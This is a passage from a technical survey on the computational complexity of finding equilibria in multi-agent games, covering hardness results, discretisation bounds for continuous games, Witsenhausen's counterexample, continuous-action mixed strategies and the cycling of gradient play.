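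Allen explains Goldsmith and Mundhenk's proof, which again uses tilings. The first team needs a valid tiling whose bottom row is not the top row of any valid tiling. The second team can defeat a bad choice by producing a valid tiling with that row at the top. The proof needs at least two members on each team, because a single member would see all the squares and could fake a tiling. Goldsmith and Mundhenk left the case of one-member teams open. Allen changed the question so that the first team must expect a positive reward only when the second team also expects one. This excludes opponents who would give up their own reward to hurt the other side. The new version is complete for the same class for teams of any size.

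These team results concern deterministic policies that the first team commits to in advance, so they do not directly address the problem of finding an equilibrium, in which both sides may randomise. In the pursuit game, a pursuer who commits to one deterministic policy can guarantee at most 0.8, compared with 8/9 for one who randomises.

### General rewards

With general rewards, finding an equilibrium is hard even if there is only one step and nothing to observe. Chen, Deng and Teng proved in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) that this problem is PPAD-complete for two-player matrix games, which are given as tables of payoffs.

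*A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (Goldberg, 2011) describes the path problem behind PPAD. The problem uses a directed graph with $2^n$ vertices, each with at most one arrow going in and at most one going out. A small circuit computes where each arrow leads, and another computes where it comes from. One vertex has an arrow going out but none coming in. The path that starts there must end somewhere, so at least one other endpoint exists. The task is to find any other endpoint. Following the path works, but with $n = 100$ it could take $10^{30}$ steps.

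This is closely related to Nash's theorem, which relies on fixed-point theorems that path-following arguments of this kind can prove. Conversely, Chen and colleagues show how to turn a given fixed-point problem into a two-player game in which every equilibrium yields a solution to the problem. The players' probabilities encode numbers, and the equilibrium conditions force those numbers to satisfy arithmetic relations.

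Goldberg gives an argument by Nimrod Megiddo that the problem is unlikely to be NP-complete. Suppose one could turn every logical formula into a matrix game whose equilibria show whether the formula has a solution. Every game has an equilibrium, and a two-player equilibrium is easy to check, so for any formula without a solution, an equilibrium would be a short proof that it has none. Most researchers doubt that such short proofs always exist. This argument fails for POMGs, where checking an equilibrium is itself PSPACE-hard.

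How much does it help to accept an approximate equilibrium? For payoffs between 0 and 1, Chen and colleagues show that the problem remains PPAD-complete if ε shrinks like $1/n^c$, where $n$ is the number of actions and $c$ is any positive constant. An algorithm that is polynomial in both $n$ and $1/\varepsilon$ therefore exists only if every PPAD problem is easy. For a fixed ε, an algorithm by Lipton, Markakis and Mehta takes

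$$n^{O(\log n / \varepsilon^2)}$$

steps, which is quasi-polynomial time. It works because a small random sample of actions from an exact equilibrium is usually an approximate equilibrium, so one can search through all the small samples. This is little help in a POMG, since $n$ is then the number of deterministic policies, which is already doubly exponential in $H$.

In matrix games, relaxing Nash equilibrium to correlated equilibrium makes computation easy, because a linear program finds a correlated equilibrium in polynomial time. In POMGs, even a coarse correlated equilibrium is hard to compute, because with one player it is an optimal policy, and finding one is PSPACE-hard.

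### Fully observed games with general rewards

Markov games help separate the effect of general rewards on the difficulty of finding an equilibrium from that of hidden information. With a finite horizon and simultaneous moves, the problem is PPAD-complete, just as in a matrix game. Jin and colleagues note that if only one player acts in each state, backward induction finds an equilibrium in polynomial time, because each one-shot game it solves has a single decision-maker.

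The turn-based case becomes hard again if the horizon is infinite and the players must use stationary policies. Jin and colleagues proved this for games with many players, and Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang for games with two. Hansen and Nie (2025), in *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria in Discounted Perfect Information Stochastic Games*, completed the classification for two players by showing that finding an exact stationary equilibrium is PPAD-complete. They also proved that, with payoffs between 0 and 1, finding an ε-approximate stationary equilibrium is hard for every ε below $(3 - 2\sqrt{2})/288$, or about 0.0006. Earlier proofs gave no specific threshold.

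With three players, an algorithm may also be unable to write an equilibrium out as a list of fractions. Hansen and Nie construct three-player games whose only stationary equilibrium contains irrational probabilities, even though all the numbers in the game are rational.

POMGs with history-dependent policies inherit the hardness of matrix games, since a matrix game is a POMG with one state and one step. The hardness of the turn-based games does not carry over, because it comes from restricting policies to be stationary. If policies in those games may also depend on the time step, Jin and colleagues find an equilibrium in polynomial time, provided the discount factor is not too close to 1.

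### Which results are unconditional?

Some of these results are certain, and others depend on separations between classes that nobody has proved.

| Problem | Complexity | Does it rule out a polynomial-time algorithm? |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to simple fixed policies, finite horizon | PSPACE-complete | if P ≠ PSPACE |
| Best joint policy in a Dec-POMDP | NEXP-complete | yes |
| Guaranteed reward for one of two competing teams | NEXP<sup>NP</sup>-complete | yes |
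| Equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum POMG | PSPACE-hard, solvable in exponential time | if P ≠ PSPACE |
| Equilibrium of a two-player matrix game | PPAD-complete | if some PPAD problem is outside P |
| Optimal value of an infinite-horizon POMDP | undecidable | yes, and any other algorithm |

The Dec-POMDP hardness result is unconditional because P is known to differ from NEXP. It doesn't prove that the problem takes doubly exponential time, although every known general method does in the worst case. The problem takes more than exponential time if EXP differs from NEXP, which is conjectured but not proven.

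P versus NP is still unresolved as of December 2026. If P equals NP, then every PPAD problem has a polynomial-time algorithm and EXP equals NEXP. Proving that PPAD is hard, or that EXP and NEXP differ, would therefore prove that P differs from NP, so neither has been proved. P ≠ PSPACE is a weaker claim, since it would follow from P ≠ NP, but it is also unproven.

There is one unconditional result about approximate equilibria in matrix games, but it bounds communication instead of computing time. *Communication Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Babichenko and Rubinstein, 2016) studies two players who each have $N$ actions and know only their own payoffs. For some constant ε, the players must exchange a number of bits that grows polynomially with $N$ to reach an ε-Nash equilibrium, however much computing power they have.

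All the results about computing time assume that the players already know the game's tables, so collecting more data cannot remove the difficulty. They are also worst-case results. Lusena and colleagues stress that existing algorithms are fast and nearly optimal on many POMDPs, even if no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee near-optimal results on all of them.

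## What do continuous states and observations add to the difficulty?

When states and observations are continuous, beliefs and policies no longer fit in finite tables, so a computer can usually store only an approximation of them. Finding an equilibrium then requires replacing the game with a finite one that is close enough, and solving the finite one.

### Beliefs and policies as functions

The probability density that describes a player's belief can quickly become complicated. Suppose a robot is somewhere on a line and its sensor measures only the distance to a beacon. After one reading, the density has two peaks, one on each side of the beacon. After the robot moves and takes a reading from a second beacon, the peaks have different heights and widths.

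The usual way to store such a density is to divide the space into cells and keep one number per cell. With 10 cells per coordinate, a density over positions in the plane takes 100 numbers. But the belief must also cover the other players' histories, as in a finite POMG. If observations have two coordinates and actions have one, an opponent's history at step 3 is $(o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, o_3)$, which has eight coordinates. Adding the two position coordinates makes ten, so the belief takes $10^{10}$ numbers.

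Policies have the same problem. A history at step $h$ has $2h + (h-1) = 3h - 1$ coordinates, so a policy is a function on a space that gains three dimensions with every step. With 10 grid points per coordinate and $H = 3$, a player has

$$10^2 + 10^5 + 10^8 = 100{,}100{,}100$$

histories. The table shows how this number grows.

| $H$ | Coordinates of the longest history | Histories, 10 points per coordinate | Histories, 20 points per coordinate |
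|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 100 | 400 |
| 2 | 5 | 100,100 | 3,200,400 |
| 3 | 8 | 100,100,100 | $2.6 \times 10^{10}$ |
| 5 | 14 | $1.0 \times 10^{14}$ | $1.6 \times 10^{18}$ |
| 10 | 29 | $1.0 \times 10^{29}$ | $5.4 \times 10^{37}$ |

A deterministic policy can ignore the player's own past actions, which reduces the count for $H = 3$ and 10 points to 1,010,100, but the count still grows exponentially in $H$. The number of observations is fixed by the problem in a finite game, whereas here it depends on the accuracy required. Halving the grid spacing multiplies the number of histories at step 3 by $2^8 = 256$.

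### How fine must the grid be?

A grid is useful only if an equilibrium of the finite game is an approximate equilibrium of the original game. This holds if the game is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that when a state, action or observation moves by a distance $\delta$, the rewards and probability densities change by at most a constant times $\delta$.

If all the sets are bounded, we can divide them into finitely many cells and build a rounded game. In this game, every state and action has the same effect as the centre of its cell, and the joint observation density is averaged over each combination of cells. An observation's exact position within its cell is then noise, unrelated to the state or to anything the other players see, so a player gains nothing by using it. The rounded game is therefore equivalent to a finite POMG. At an equilibrium of that POMG, no player can gain by deviating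 in the rounded game, even by using exact observations.

Let rewards lie between 0 and 1. Suppose rounding changes each reward by at most $\rho$, and changes the probabilities of the next state and observation by at most $\kappa$ in total at each step. Now run the original game and the rounded game side by side with the same policies. One can couple their random draws so that they follow the same course until they separate, which happens with probability at most $\kappa$ per step. By step $h$ they have separated with probability at most $h\kappa$, so the expected rewards at that step differ by at most $\rho + h\kappa$. Summing over the steps, each player's return differs by at most

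$$H\rho + \frac{H(H+1)}{2}\,\kappa.$$

This applies to every joint policy. A deviation may be worth that much more in the original game than in the rounded one, and the equilibrium policies may be worth that much less. Therefore

$$\text{NE-gap}(\pi) \le 2H\rho + H(H+1)\,\kappa.$$

The second term grows with the square of the horizon because an early separation can affect every later reward. With discounting, the bound becomes $2\rho/(1-\gamma) + 2\kappa/(1-\gamma)^2$, so $\kappa$ is multiplied by 20,000 when $\gamma = 0.99$.

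Suppose every coordinate runs from 0 to 1, and $\rho$ and $\kappa$ both equal the grid spacing $\delta$. For $H = 3$, the bound is $18\delta$. Ten points per coordinate guarantee only that the gap is at most 1.8, in a game whose returns cannot exceed 3. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 takes 180 points per coordinate, which produces about $10^{18}$ histories at step 3 alone. The bound is a worst case. A much coarser grid may do well in a particular game, but proving that requires a different argument.

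Even when a modest grid is enough, the finite game may be hard to solve. *Intractable Problems in Control Theory* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1986) studies a one-step team problem in which two agents each see a private number drawn uniformly from $[0,1]$ and each choose a number in $[0,1]$. They share a cost that is a Lipschitz function of all four numbers, with constant 1. A grid of spacing $\varepsilon/8$ gives the lowest possible cost to within $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is 800 points per coordinate, but each agent has $800^{800}$ deterministic policies. The paper proves that an algorithm can find the lowest cost to within $\varepsilon$, in time bounded by one polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ for all such cost functions, if and only if P = NP. With one decision-maker, the same kind of grid solves many smooth control problems in time polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$.

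They also found that a single continuous problem can be hard in the sense of complexity theory, because there are always more digits to compute. A single finite game cannot be hard in this sense, since a program could store its answer. If P ≠ NP, there is one fixed cost function for which no algorithm that looks up the function's values can solve the problem in time polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$.

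### When the game is not smooth

The grid argument puts no conditions on the policies, which can be discontinuous, but it does need smooth rewards and probabilities. If a reward of 1 is available only within a billionth of some unknown point, an algorithm that samples the reward function at a million places will almost certainly miss it. For this reason, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis consider smoothness necessary for any realistic algorithm.

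Ordinary jumps in the rewards also cause trouble. If a pursuer catches an evader by coming within one metre, the reward changes from 0 to 1 at that distance, and $\rho = 1$ for every grid. This may matter little if random motion rarely leaves the players about one metre apart, but an evader who can control its position exactly may choose to stay just beyond that distance.

For observations, how fine the grid must be depends on the noise. If a sensor adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$, moving the state by a small $\delta$ changes the distribution of readings by about $0.4\,\delta/s$. A sensor ten times more precise therefore needs a grid ten times finer. Without noise, two different positions always produce different readings, so their distributions do not overlap however close the positions are, and $\kappa = 1$.

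The failure matters because players can communicate through very small differences in position. A player could move to 0.3700002 instead of 0.37, and a partner with a perfect sensor could read the last digit as a message. A grid too coarse to distinguish the two positions erases that message. Infinitely precise observations also allowed some of the games in the section on existence to have no equilibrium.

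If the rewards and probabilities are continuous but not Lipschitz, a fine enough grid may still work. However, as in the theorem of Saldi and colleagues, we have no bound on how fine the grid must be.

### Unbounded states

No finite grid covers an unbounded state space, such as the whole plane. Mavroforas and Roosta (2026), in *Equilibrium Learning in Unbounded Stochastic Games with Gaussian Transitions*, treat games in which the next state is

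$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t) + w_t,$$

where $w_t$ is Gaussian noise and the players do not know the function $f$ in advance. Following Saldi and colleagues, they put a grid on a large box and add one extra state that stands for everything outside it. The box grows as the computation proceeds. For any bounded set of starting states and any $\varepsilon > 0$, a large enough box and a fine enough grid give an ε-Nash equilibrium of the original game from those states.

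Mavroforas and Roosta's algorithm learns $f$ from one uninterrupted run of the game and repeatedly solves a finite game based on its current estimate. The error in the players' values has two parts, both multiplied by $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. The first comes from the error in the estimated transitions, and the second measures how far the computed policies still are from a limit. They assume that the second part goes to zero. It might not, because a game can have several equilibria and the solver may keep switching between them as the estimate changes.

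In a test with two players, a one-dimensional state for each player and a common reward, the value error fell below 0.05 after 151 or 312 interactions, depending on the smoothness that the learning method assumed. The result does not cover POMGs because all players see the complete history of states and actions. Mavroforas and Roosta leave partial observability to future work.

### Linear dynamics and Gaussian noise

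Continuous beliefs are easy for a single player to handle in an important case, where the next state is a linear function of the current state and action plus Gaussian noise, and the observation is a linear function of the state plus Gaussian noise. If the initial belief is Gaussian, every later belief is also Gaussian, so a mean and a covariance matrix describe it completely. A belief about a position in the plane then takes five numbers at every step.

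The Kalman filter computes them. In one dimension, suppose the belief before an observation has mean $m$ and variance $P$, and the player observes $y = x + v$, where $v$ has variance $R$. The new mean and variance are

$$m' = m + \frac{P}{P+R}\,(y - m), \qquad P' = \frac{PR}{P+R}.$$

If the prior mean is $m = 0$, the prior variance is $P = 4$ and the noise variance is $R = 1$, a reading of 5 moves the mean to 4 and reduces the variance to 0.8. The new variance does not depend on the reading or on the player's earlier actions, so the player cannot improve the estimate by acting differently. If the costs are also quadratic, the best action is a linear function of the estimated mean.

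Several players with private observations generally lose this simplicity, because each has to estimate what the others have estimated. A one-step example shows how this works. Let $x$ be a standard normal variable, and let player $i$ observe $y_i = x + v_i$, where the errors are independent with variance 1. Each player chooses $u_i$ to minimise the expected value of

$$(u_i - x)^2 + (u_i - u_j)^2,$$

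which rewards being close both to $x$ and to the other player. The best response is the average of player $i$'s estimates of $x$ and $u_j$. Player 1's estimate of $x$ is $y_1/2$. Player 1's estimate of player 2's estimate is $y_1/4$, and the next level, player 1's estimate of player 2's estimate of player 1's estimate, is $y_1/8$. With their weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the levels add up to

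$$u_1 = \left(\tfrac14 + \tfrac1{16} + \tfrac1{64} + \dots\right) y_1 = \tfrac13\, y_1.$$

The regress is infinite, but it has a finite answer because every level is a multiple of the same number $y_1$.

In a game with several steps, a player usually can't summarize its history in a list of numbers of fixed length. Suppose the players' actions affect the state. If player 2 acts on an estimate of the state, player 1 has two hidden numbers to track, the state and player 2's estimate. If player 1 acts on estimates of both, player 2 has three to track, player 1 then has four, and so on. The players can always use their complete histories instead, but those grow with every step.

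*Online Competitive Information Gathering for Partially Observable Trajectory Games* (Krusniak, Xu et al., 2025) calls this a belief hierarchy and describes how earlier methods truncate it. One controller for several robots models beliefs about the state but not beliefs about beliefs, which limits how well the robots can compete over information. Other methods model the hierarchy to a chosen depth, but the computation required grows exponentially with that depth. The paper's own method avoids the hierarchy by tracking a single joint distribution over states and recent observation histories, which it approximates with random samples called particles. However, players forget older observations, and the method covers only deterministic policies.

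### Witsenhausen's counterexample

Even when two players share the same goal and each acts only once, linear dynamics and Gaussian noise do not guarantee that the best policies are linear. Witsenhausen (1968), in *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control*, disproved that conjecture with the following problem:

1. The initial state $x_0$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. Player 1 observes it exactly.
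2. Player 1 chooses $u_1$, and the state becomes $x_1 = x_0 + u_1$.
3. Player 2 observes $y = x_1 + v$, where $v$ is independent Gaussian noise with variance 1.
4. Player 2 chooses $u_2$, and the final state is $x_2 = x_1 - u_2$.

Both players want to minimise

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[k^2 u_1^2 + x_2^2\right].$$

Player 1 observes the state perfectly but incurs a cost for moving it, whereas player 2 can move it at no cost but observes it imprecisely. With the reward set to minus the cost, this is a continuous Dec-POMDP with $H = 2$. If player 2 also knew $x_0$, the problem would be trivial, because player 1 could do nothing and player 2 could choose $u_2 = x_0$, which gives a cost of 0.

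The standard benchmark is $\sigma = 5$ and $k = 0.2$. If player 1 uses a linear policy, then $x_1 = \lambda x_0$ for some number $\lambda$. The state $x_1$ is still Gaussian, so the Kalman formula gives player 2's error, and the total cost is

$$J(\lambda) = k^2\sigma^2(1-\lambda)^2 + \frac{\lambda^2\sigma^2}{1 + \lambda^2\sigma^2} = (1-\lambda)^2 + \frac{25\lambda^2}{1 + 25\lambda^2}.$$

Doing nothing ($\lambda = 1$) gives a cost of 0.9615, and moving the state all the way to zero ($\lambda = 0$) gives a cost of 1. The lowest cost a linear policy can achieve is 0.96, only 0.16% less than doing nothing. Player 1 can achieve it either by barely moving the state ($\lambda \approx 0.958$) or by moving it nearly to zero ($\lambda \approx 0.042$).

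Witsenhausen's policy instead moves every positive state to 5 and every negative state to −5. Player 2 then only has to tell two values apart that are ten standard deviations of noise from each other, which is almost always possible. Player 2's error nearly vanishes, and player 1's average effort costs

$$k^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[(|x_0| - 5)^2\right] = 2\left(1 - \sqrt{2/\pi}\right) \approx 0.404.$$

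Player 1's action therefore both moves the state and signals to player 2 where the state is. A linear policy is bad at signalling because it can only stretch or shrink the bell curve of states. Shrinking it leaves less for player 2 to correct, but also makes what is left harder to detect through the noise. A nonlinear policy can gather the states into well-separated groups, which are easier to tell apart through the noise.

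Two groups are not the best choice, because many states are far from both 5 and −5. More groups reduce player 1's effort, but they are closer together, so player 2 confuses them more often. The table gives the costs at the benchmark.

| Player 1's policy | Cost |
|---|---|
| Move the state to 0 | 1 |
| Do nothing | 0.9615 |
| Best linear policy | 0.96 |
| Witsenhausen's two values, ±5 | 0.4043 |
| Best two values | 0.3648 |
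| Seven steps | 0.1712 |
| Best known | about 0.167 |

In *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* (2026), Zhu and Başar calculated the cost of the best two values. The seven-step policy is from *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (2025). *Iterative Source-Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (2012) reports a cost of 0.16692462, compared with an earlier low of 0.1670790, so recent improvements at the benchmark have been tiny. But a numerical search proves only that the optimum is no higher than the cost it finds.

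### Has anyone solved it?

Witsenhausen proved that an optimal pair of policies exists, but did not find one. Finding one is hard because the cost is not a convex function of player 1's policy, so improving a policy step by step may lead to a poor local minimum. Based on experiments, Witsenhausen suspected that there are many such minima, possibly infinitely many.

Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, settled when linear policies are optimal. If $\sigma \le 1/2$, they are always optimal. If $\sigma > 1/2$, they are optimal exactly when $k$ is at least

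$$k_c = (2-q)\sqrt{1-q^2}, \quad \text{where } q \in (0,1) \text{ solves } \sigma^2 q\,(2-q)(1+q)^2 = 1.$$

For $\sigma = 5$ this gives $k_c \approx 1.98$, about ten times the benchmark's $k$. Signalling is worthwhile unless the penalty for moving the state is very large.

Below the boundary, Lu and Li proved that the optimal policy cannot have a simple form. If player 1's optimal policy moves the state from $x$ to $f(x)$, the ratio $f(x)/x$ keeps varying between two different positive limits as $x$ grows. This excludes every policy with finitely many steps or finitely many polynomial pieces, along with a much larger class of functions called tame. Such policies can still come very close to the optimal cost, but none of them reaches it.

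The question of linear policies has an exact answer, but the optimal policy and cost at the benchmark remain unknown. Zhu and Başar confirm that nobody has a closed-form solution in general, even for two stages. *Finite Model Approximations and Asymptotic Optimality of Quantized Policies* (2015) shows that policies from finite models approach the optimal cost as the models become finer, so the remaining difficulty is solving those models.

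Adding a third player complicates even the linear case. Zhu and Başar study a chain in which each later player sees only a noisy version of the state left by the previous one. If the signalling players use linear policies, a single variance summarises everything earlier in the chain, whereas with nonlinear policies the whole shape of the distribution matters. At $\sigma^2 = 25$ and $k = 0.2$, they found three local minima among the linear policies. The best has a cost of about 0.901 and divides the work between the first two players. If $\sigma^2$ falls below about 21.9 or rises above about 28.2, a different minimum becomes the best, and the optimal linear policies change abruptly.

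### The discrete version is NP-complete

Researchers had had little success solving Witsenhausen's problem on a grid, and Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis explained why by showing that a discrete version is NP-complete. In this version, $x_0$, $v$ and the actions are integers, the input lists the probabilities of $x_0$ and $v$, and the problem is to decide whether some pair of policies has a cost of at most $B$.

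The proof starts from the problem of sorting a list of triples, drawn from a set of elements, into three groups so that no two triples in a group overlap and the first group covers every element of the set. Each possible value of $x_0$ stands for one element of one triple. Player 1 shifts that value by 0, 1 or −1, which assigns the triple to a group. The penalty for a final error is so high that player 2 must always identify $x_1$ exactly. The possible noise values are chosen so that player 2 can do this only if all three elements of a triple receive the same shift and overlapping triples receive different ones. The budget $B$ forces player 1 to leave just enough values unshifted to cover every element once.

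*On the Inapproximability of the Discrete Witsenhausen Problem* (2019) shows that, with arbitrary distributions, even approximating the optimal cost to within a factor of $n^{2-c}$ is hard for any constant $c > 0$, where $n$ grows with the size of the problem.

Both results rely on specially designed noise, so they do not prove that the Gaussian problem, which has only two parameters, $k$ and $\sigma$, is hard. If P ≠ NP, they rule out an efficient method that works for every distribution. A fast algorithm for the Gaussian case would therefore have to use the specific shape of the Gaussian distribution.

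### Optimal teams and equilibria

Witsenhausen's counterexample is about the best joint policy of a team, but finding a Nash equilibrium of the same game is easy. If either player uses a linear policy, the other faces a one-player problem with Gaussian noise and quadratic costs, whose best solution is linear. Witsenhausen used this to show that the best linear policies are best responses to each other, even when nonlinear policies are allowed. These policies therefore form an exact Nash equilibrium, although their cost of 0.96 is almost six times the best known.

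The benchmark has three linear equilibria that leave the mean at zero. Two are the policies with cost 0.96. In the third, $\lambda \approx 0.303$ and the cost is about 1.18, so the players would do better if player 1 did nothing and player 2 responded optimally. As in the rescue game, the players can do better only by changing their policies together, because signalling helps only if player 1 starts sending a signal and player 2 starts reading it.

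This also limits algorithms that improve one player's policy at a time. If they start from linear policies, every best response is also linear, so they never reach policies that use signalling.

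## What do continuous actions add to the difficulty?

Continuous actions can make an equilibrium hard to compute even if the game lasts one step and nobody observes anything. Suppose each player's action is a point in $[0,1]^d$, such as the settings of $d$ joints in a robot arm, and moving every coordinate of an action by at most $\delta$ changes the rewards by at most $\delta$. Solving the game on a grid, as in the previous section, then gives a $\delta$-Nash equilibrium if every action lies within $\delta$ of a grid point. For $\delta = 0.05$, ten points per coordinate are enough. This gives each player 10 actions with one joint but a million with six, at which point the payoff table for two players has a trillion entries.

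Grids therefore work well in low dimensions. In high dimensions players need other methods, which run into difficulties of their own.

### Mixed strategies as probability measures

When the actions form a continuum, a mixed strategy in a one-step game is a probability measure on them. Its support is, roughly, the set of actions the player might use.

Even when actions are continuous, an equilibrium strategy can have small support. *Simultaneous incremental support adjustment and metagame solving* (Martin and Sandholm, 2024) includes a benchmark in which player 1 chooses $x$ and player 2 chooses $y$, both in $[-1,1]$, and player 2 pays player 1 $(x-y)^2$. At equilibrium, player 1 chooses −1 or 1 with equal probability and player 2 chooses 0. Player 1's mixture earns an average of $1 + y^2$ against any $y$, which is at least 1, and no $x$ earns more than 1 against 0, so the value of the game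 is 1.

The support can also be a whole interval. Irving Glicksberg and Oliver Gross studied a game on $[0,1]$ in which player 2 pays player 1

$$u(x,y) = \frac{(1+x)(1+y)(1-xy)}{(1+xy)^2}.$$

In its only equilibrium, each player's number is at most $t$ with probability $\frac{4}{\pi}\arctan\sqrt{t}$. To check this, let player 2 use that distribution and substitute $y = s^2$. The expected payoff of any $x$ is then

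$$\frac{4}{\pi}(1+x)\int_0^1 \frac{1-xs^2}{(1+xs^2)^2}\,ds = \frac{4}{\pi}(1+x)\left[\frac{s}{1+xs^2}\right]_0^1 = \frac{4}{\pi}.$$

Every $x$ gives the same payoff, and by symmetry so does every $y$, so neither player can gain by deviating. *Separable and Low-Rank Continuous Games* (Stein, Ozdaglar and Parrilo, 2007) mentions a stranger game by Gross, whose only equilibrium uses the Cantor measure, which spreads its probability over uncountably many points whose total length is zero.

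### A search game that needs many points

An exact equilibrium may need a huge number of points even when a finite number is enough. Suppose a hider and a searcher each choose a point in the cube $[0,1]^d$. The searcher wins 1 from the hider if every coordinate of the two points differs by at most 0.1, and otherwise wins nothing. Garrec (2016), in *Continuous Patrolling and Hiding Games*, gives the solution for $d = 1$, where the value is 1/5. The same strategies, applied to each coordinate, solve the game on the cube:

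- The searcher draws each coordinate independently and uniformly from 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Every point of the cube is within reach of at least one of these $5^d$ search points, so the searcher wins with probability at least $5^{-d}$.
- The hider draws each coordinate independently and uniformly from 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. These values are more than 0.2 apart, so a single search can reach at most one of the $5^d$ hiding points, and the searcher wins with probability at most $5^{-d}$.

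The value is therefore $5^{-d}$. An optimal search strategy must find each of the $5^d$ hiding points with positive probability. Since no search point reaches two of them, the strategy needs at least $5^d$ search points, which is 15,625 for $d = 6$.

This matters only if ε is very small. If the hider plays optimally and the searcher always searches the centre of the cube, neither player can gain more than $5^{-d}$ by deviating. This is therefore an ε-Nash equilibrium with $\varepsilon = 5^{-d}$, which is 0.000064 for $d = 6$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the hider needs only a uniform choice among any 100 of the hiding points. But a searcher who uses fewer than $5^d$ points always leaves some hiding point uncovered, and so guarantees nothing, which is $5^{-d}$ less than the value of the game. By the bound for zero-sum games, this can happen in an ε-Nash equilibrium only if ε is at least $5^{-d}/2$.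 Such a small ε matters when finding the hider is worth a lot. If it is worth 15,625 instead of 1, the value for $d = 6$ is 1, and every ε-Nash equilibrium with ε below 1/2 needs all 15,625 search points.

For a fixed ε, small supports are generally enough in two-player games. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta's algorithm uses samples of size proportional to $(\log n)/\varepsilon^2$ for $n$ actions, and on a $d$-dimensional grid of actions, $\log n$ grows only in proportion to $d$. The hard part is finding the right points among the $10^d$ or more on the grid.

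A strategy with a large support may still have a short description. The optimal search strategy for $d = 6$ takes only 30 probabilities, five for each coordinate, because the coordinates are independent. Martin and Sandholm, by contrast, use an auction in which two bidders bid separately for each of three chopsticks, where a pair is worth \$1 and a single chopstick is worth nothing. In one equilibrium, a bidder's three bids form a random point on the surface of a tetrahedron with corners $(0,0,0)$, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0)$, $(\tfrac12,0,\tfrac12)$ and $(0,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, so the bids are not independent.

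The sharp cutoff at 0.1 also makes the value jump. If the search radius shrinks from 0.1 to 0.099, the hider can fit six values into each coordinate instead of five, and for $d = 6$ the value falls by about two thirds. Garrec describes a similar jump for a disc. If the disc and the search both have radius 1, searching the centre always succeeds. If the disc's radius grows to 1.01, the hider can choose a random point on the edge, and the value drops to about 0.46. For discs much larger than the search radius, nobody has a complete solution.

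### Best responses and local optima

In a one-step game with a short list of actions, a player can find a best response by trying them all. With continuous actions, the player has to maximize its payoff as a function of its action. If that function is concave, any local maximum is a best response, but otherwise a local maximum may be far from one.

Martin and Sandholm also use a smooth search game on $[0,1]$, in which the searcher at $x$ wins $1/(1 + 100(x-y)^2)$ from a hider at $y$. Suppose the hider is at 0.1 with probability 0.4 and at 0.9 with probability 0.6. The searcher's expected payoff has a peak of about 0.41 near $x = 0.1$ and another of about 0.61 near $x = 0.9$. A searcher at the lower peak can't improve by moving a little in either direction, but could gain about 0.2 by moving to the other peak.

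In high dimensions, finding a reward function's highest peak is itself a search game. Suppose the reward is zero everywhere except on a narrow bump that extends 0.1 from its centre in each coordinate. If the centre is a random one of the $5^d$ hiding points, $N$ evaluations find the bump with probability at most $N/5^d$. A 50% chance of finding it therefore requires at least 7,813 evaluations when $d = 6$ and more than 120 million when $d = 12$. A smoothness assumption helps only if it rules out bumps that are both narrow and high.

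Many algorithms therefore look for a stationary point, where no player can improve to first order. A joint action $a$ is an ε-approximate stationary point if

$$\nabla_{a_i} r_i(a) \cdot (a_i' - a_i) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every action } a_i'.$$

If each player's reward is concave in that player's own action, the left side is at least as large as the gain from switching to $a_i'$, so the point is an ε-Nash equilibrium. Without concavity, the condition does not bound the NE-gap. In the game with payoff $(x-y)^2$, every pair with $x = y$ satisfies the condition with $\varepsilon = 0$. At $x = y = 0$, player 1 earns 0, the lowest possible payoff, but could earn 1 by moving to either end.

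The same problem affects measurements of exploitability. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians*, trained a best response to estimate how exploitable their policies were in Blotto, a game of dividing resources among battlefields. Some estimates were negative, which is impossible for true exploitability. In those cases the trained response was worse than the policy it was supposed to improve on, so the estimates were only lower bounds.

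### Gradient play can spiral outwards

Gradient play means that each player repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that most increases their own reward. It can fail even when there are no misleading local optima. Let both actions lie in $[-1,1]$, and let player 2 pay player 1 the amount $xy$. The only equilibrium without randomisation is $x = y = 0$. If both players take simultaneous steps of size $\eta$, then

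$$x' = x + \eta y, \qquad y' = y - \eta x, \qquad x'^2 + y'^2 = (1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2).$$

Each step multiplies the players' distance from the equilibrium by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$. For $\eta = 0.1$, 100 steps multiply it by $1.01^{50} \approx 1.64$. Players who start at a distance of 0.5 are then at 0.82 and still haven't reached a boundary. Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't reverse it. In the limit of infinitely small steps, the players circle the equilibrium at a constant distance.

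In *ApproxED*, Martin and Sandholm (2025) attribute the cycling to jumps in the players' best responses. Player 2's best response is −1 when $x$ is positive and 1 when $x$ is negative, so player 2 has to relearn it each time $x$ changes sign. Ordinary minimisation rules out cycles because a small enough gradient step always lowers the function. That guarantee does not apply here because the two players' gradients do not come from a single function that both are trying to improve.

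The extragradient method is a simple remedy for this particular game. Each player takes a trial step, computes the gradient at the new point, and then uses that gradient to step from the original point. For $\eta = 0.1$, 100 such steps reduce the players' distance from the equilibrium to about 0.61 times its initial value.

Cycling also occurs in finite games. For example, the expected payoff in matching pennies is $xy$, where $x$ and $y are each player's probability of heads minus their probability of tails. But a linear program can solve a small finite zero-sum game directly, whereas gradient methods are often the only practical option in high-dimensional continuous games.

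### Policies with too few peaks

Algorithms for continuous control often use a Gaussian policy, in which a neural network outputs the mean and standard deviation of the action. This is fine if the equilibrium uses a single action. In zero-sum games where each player's reward is concave in their own action, Kubíček and colleagues give a method whose limit has exploitability at most

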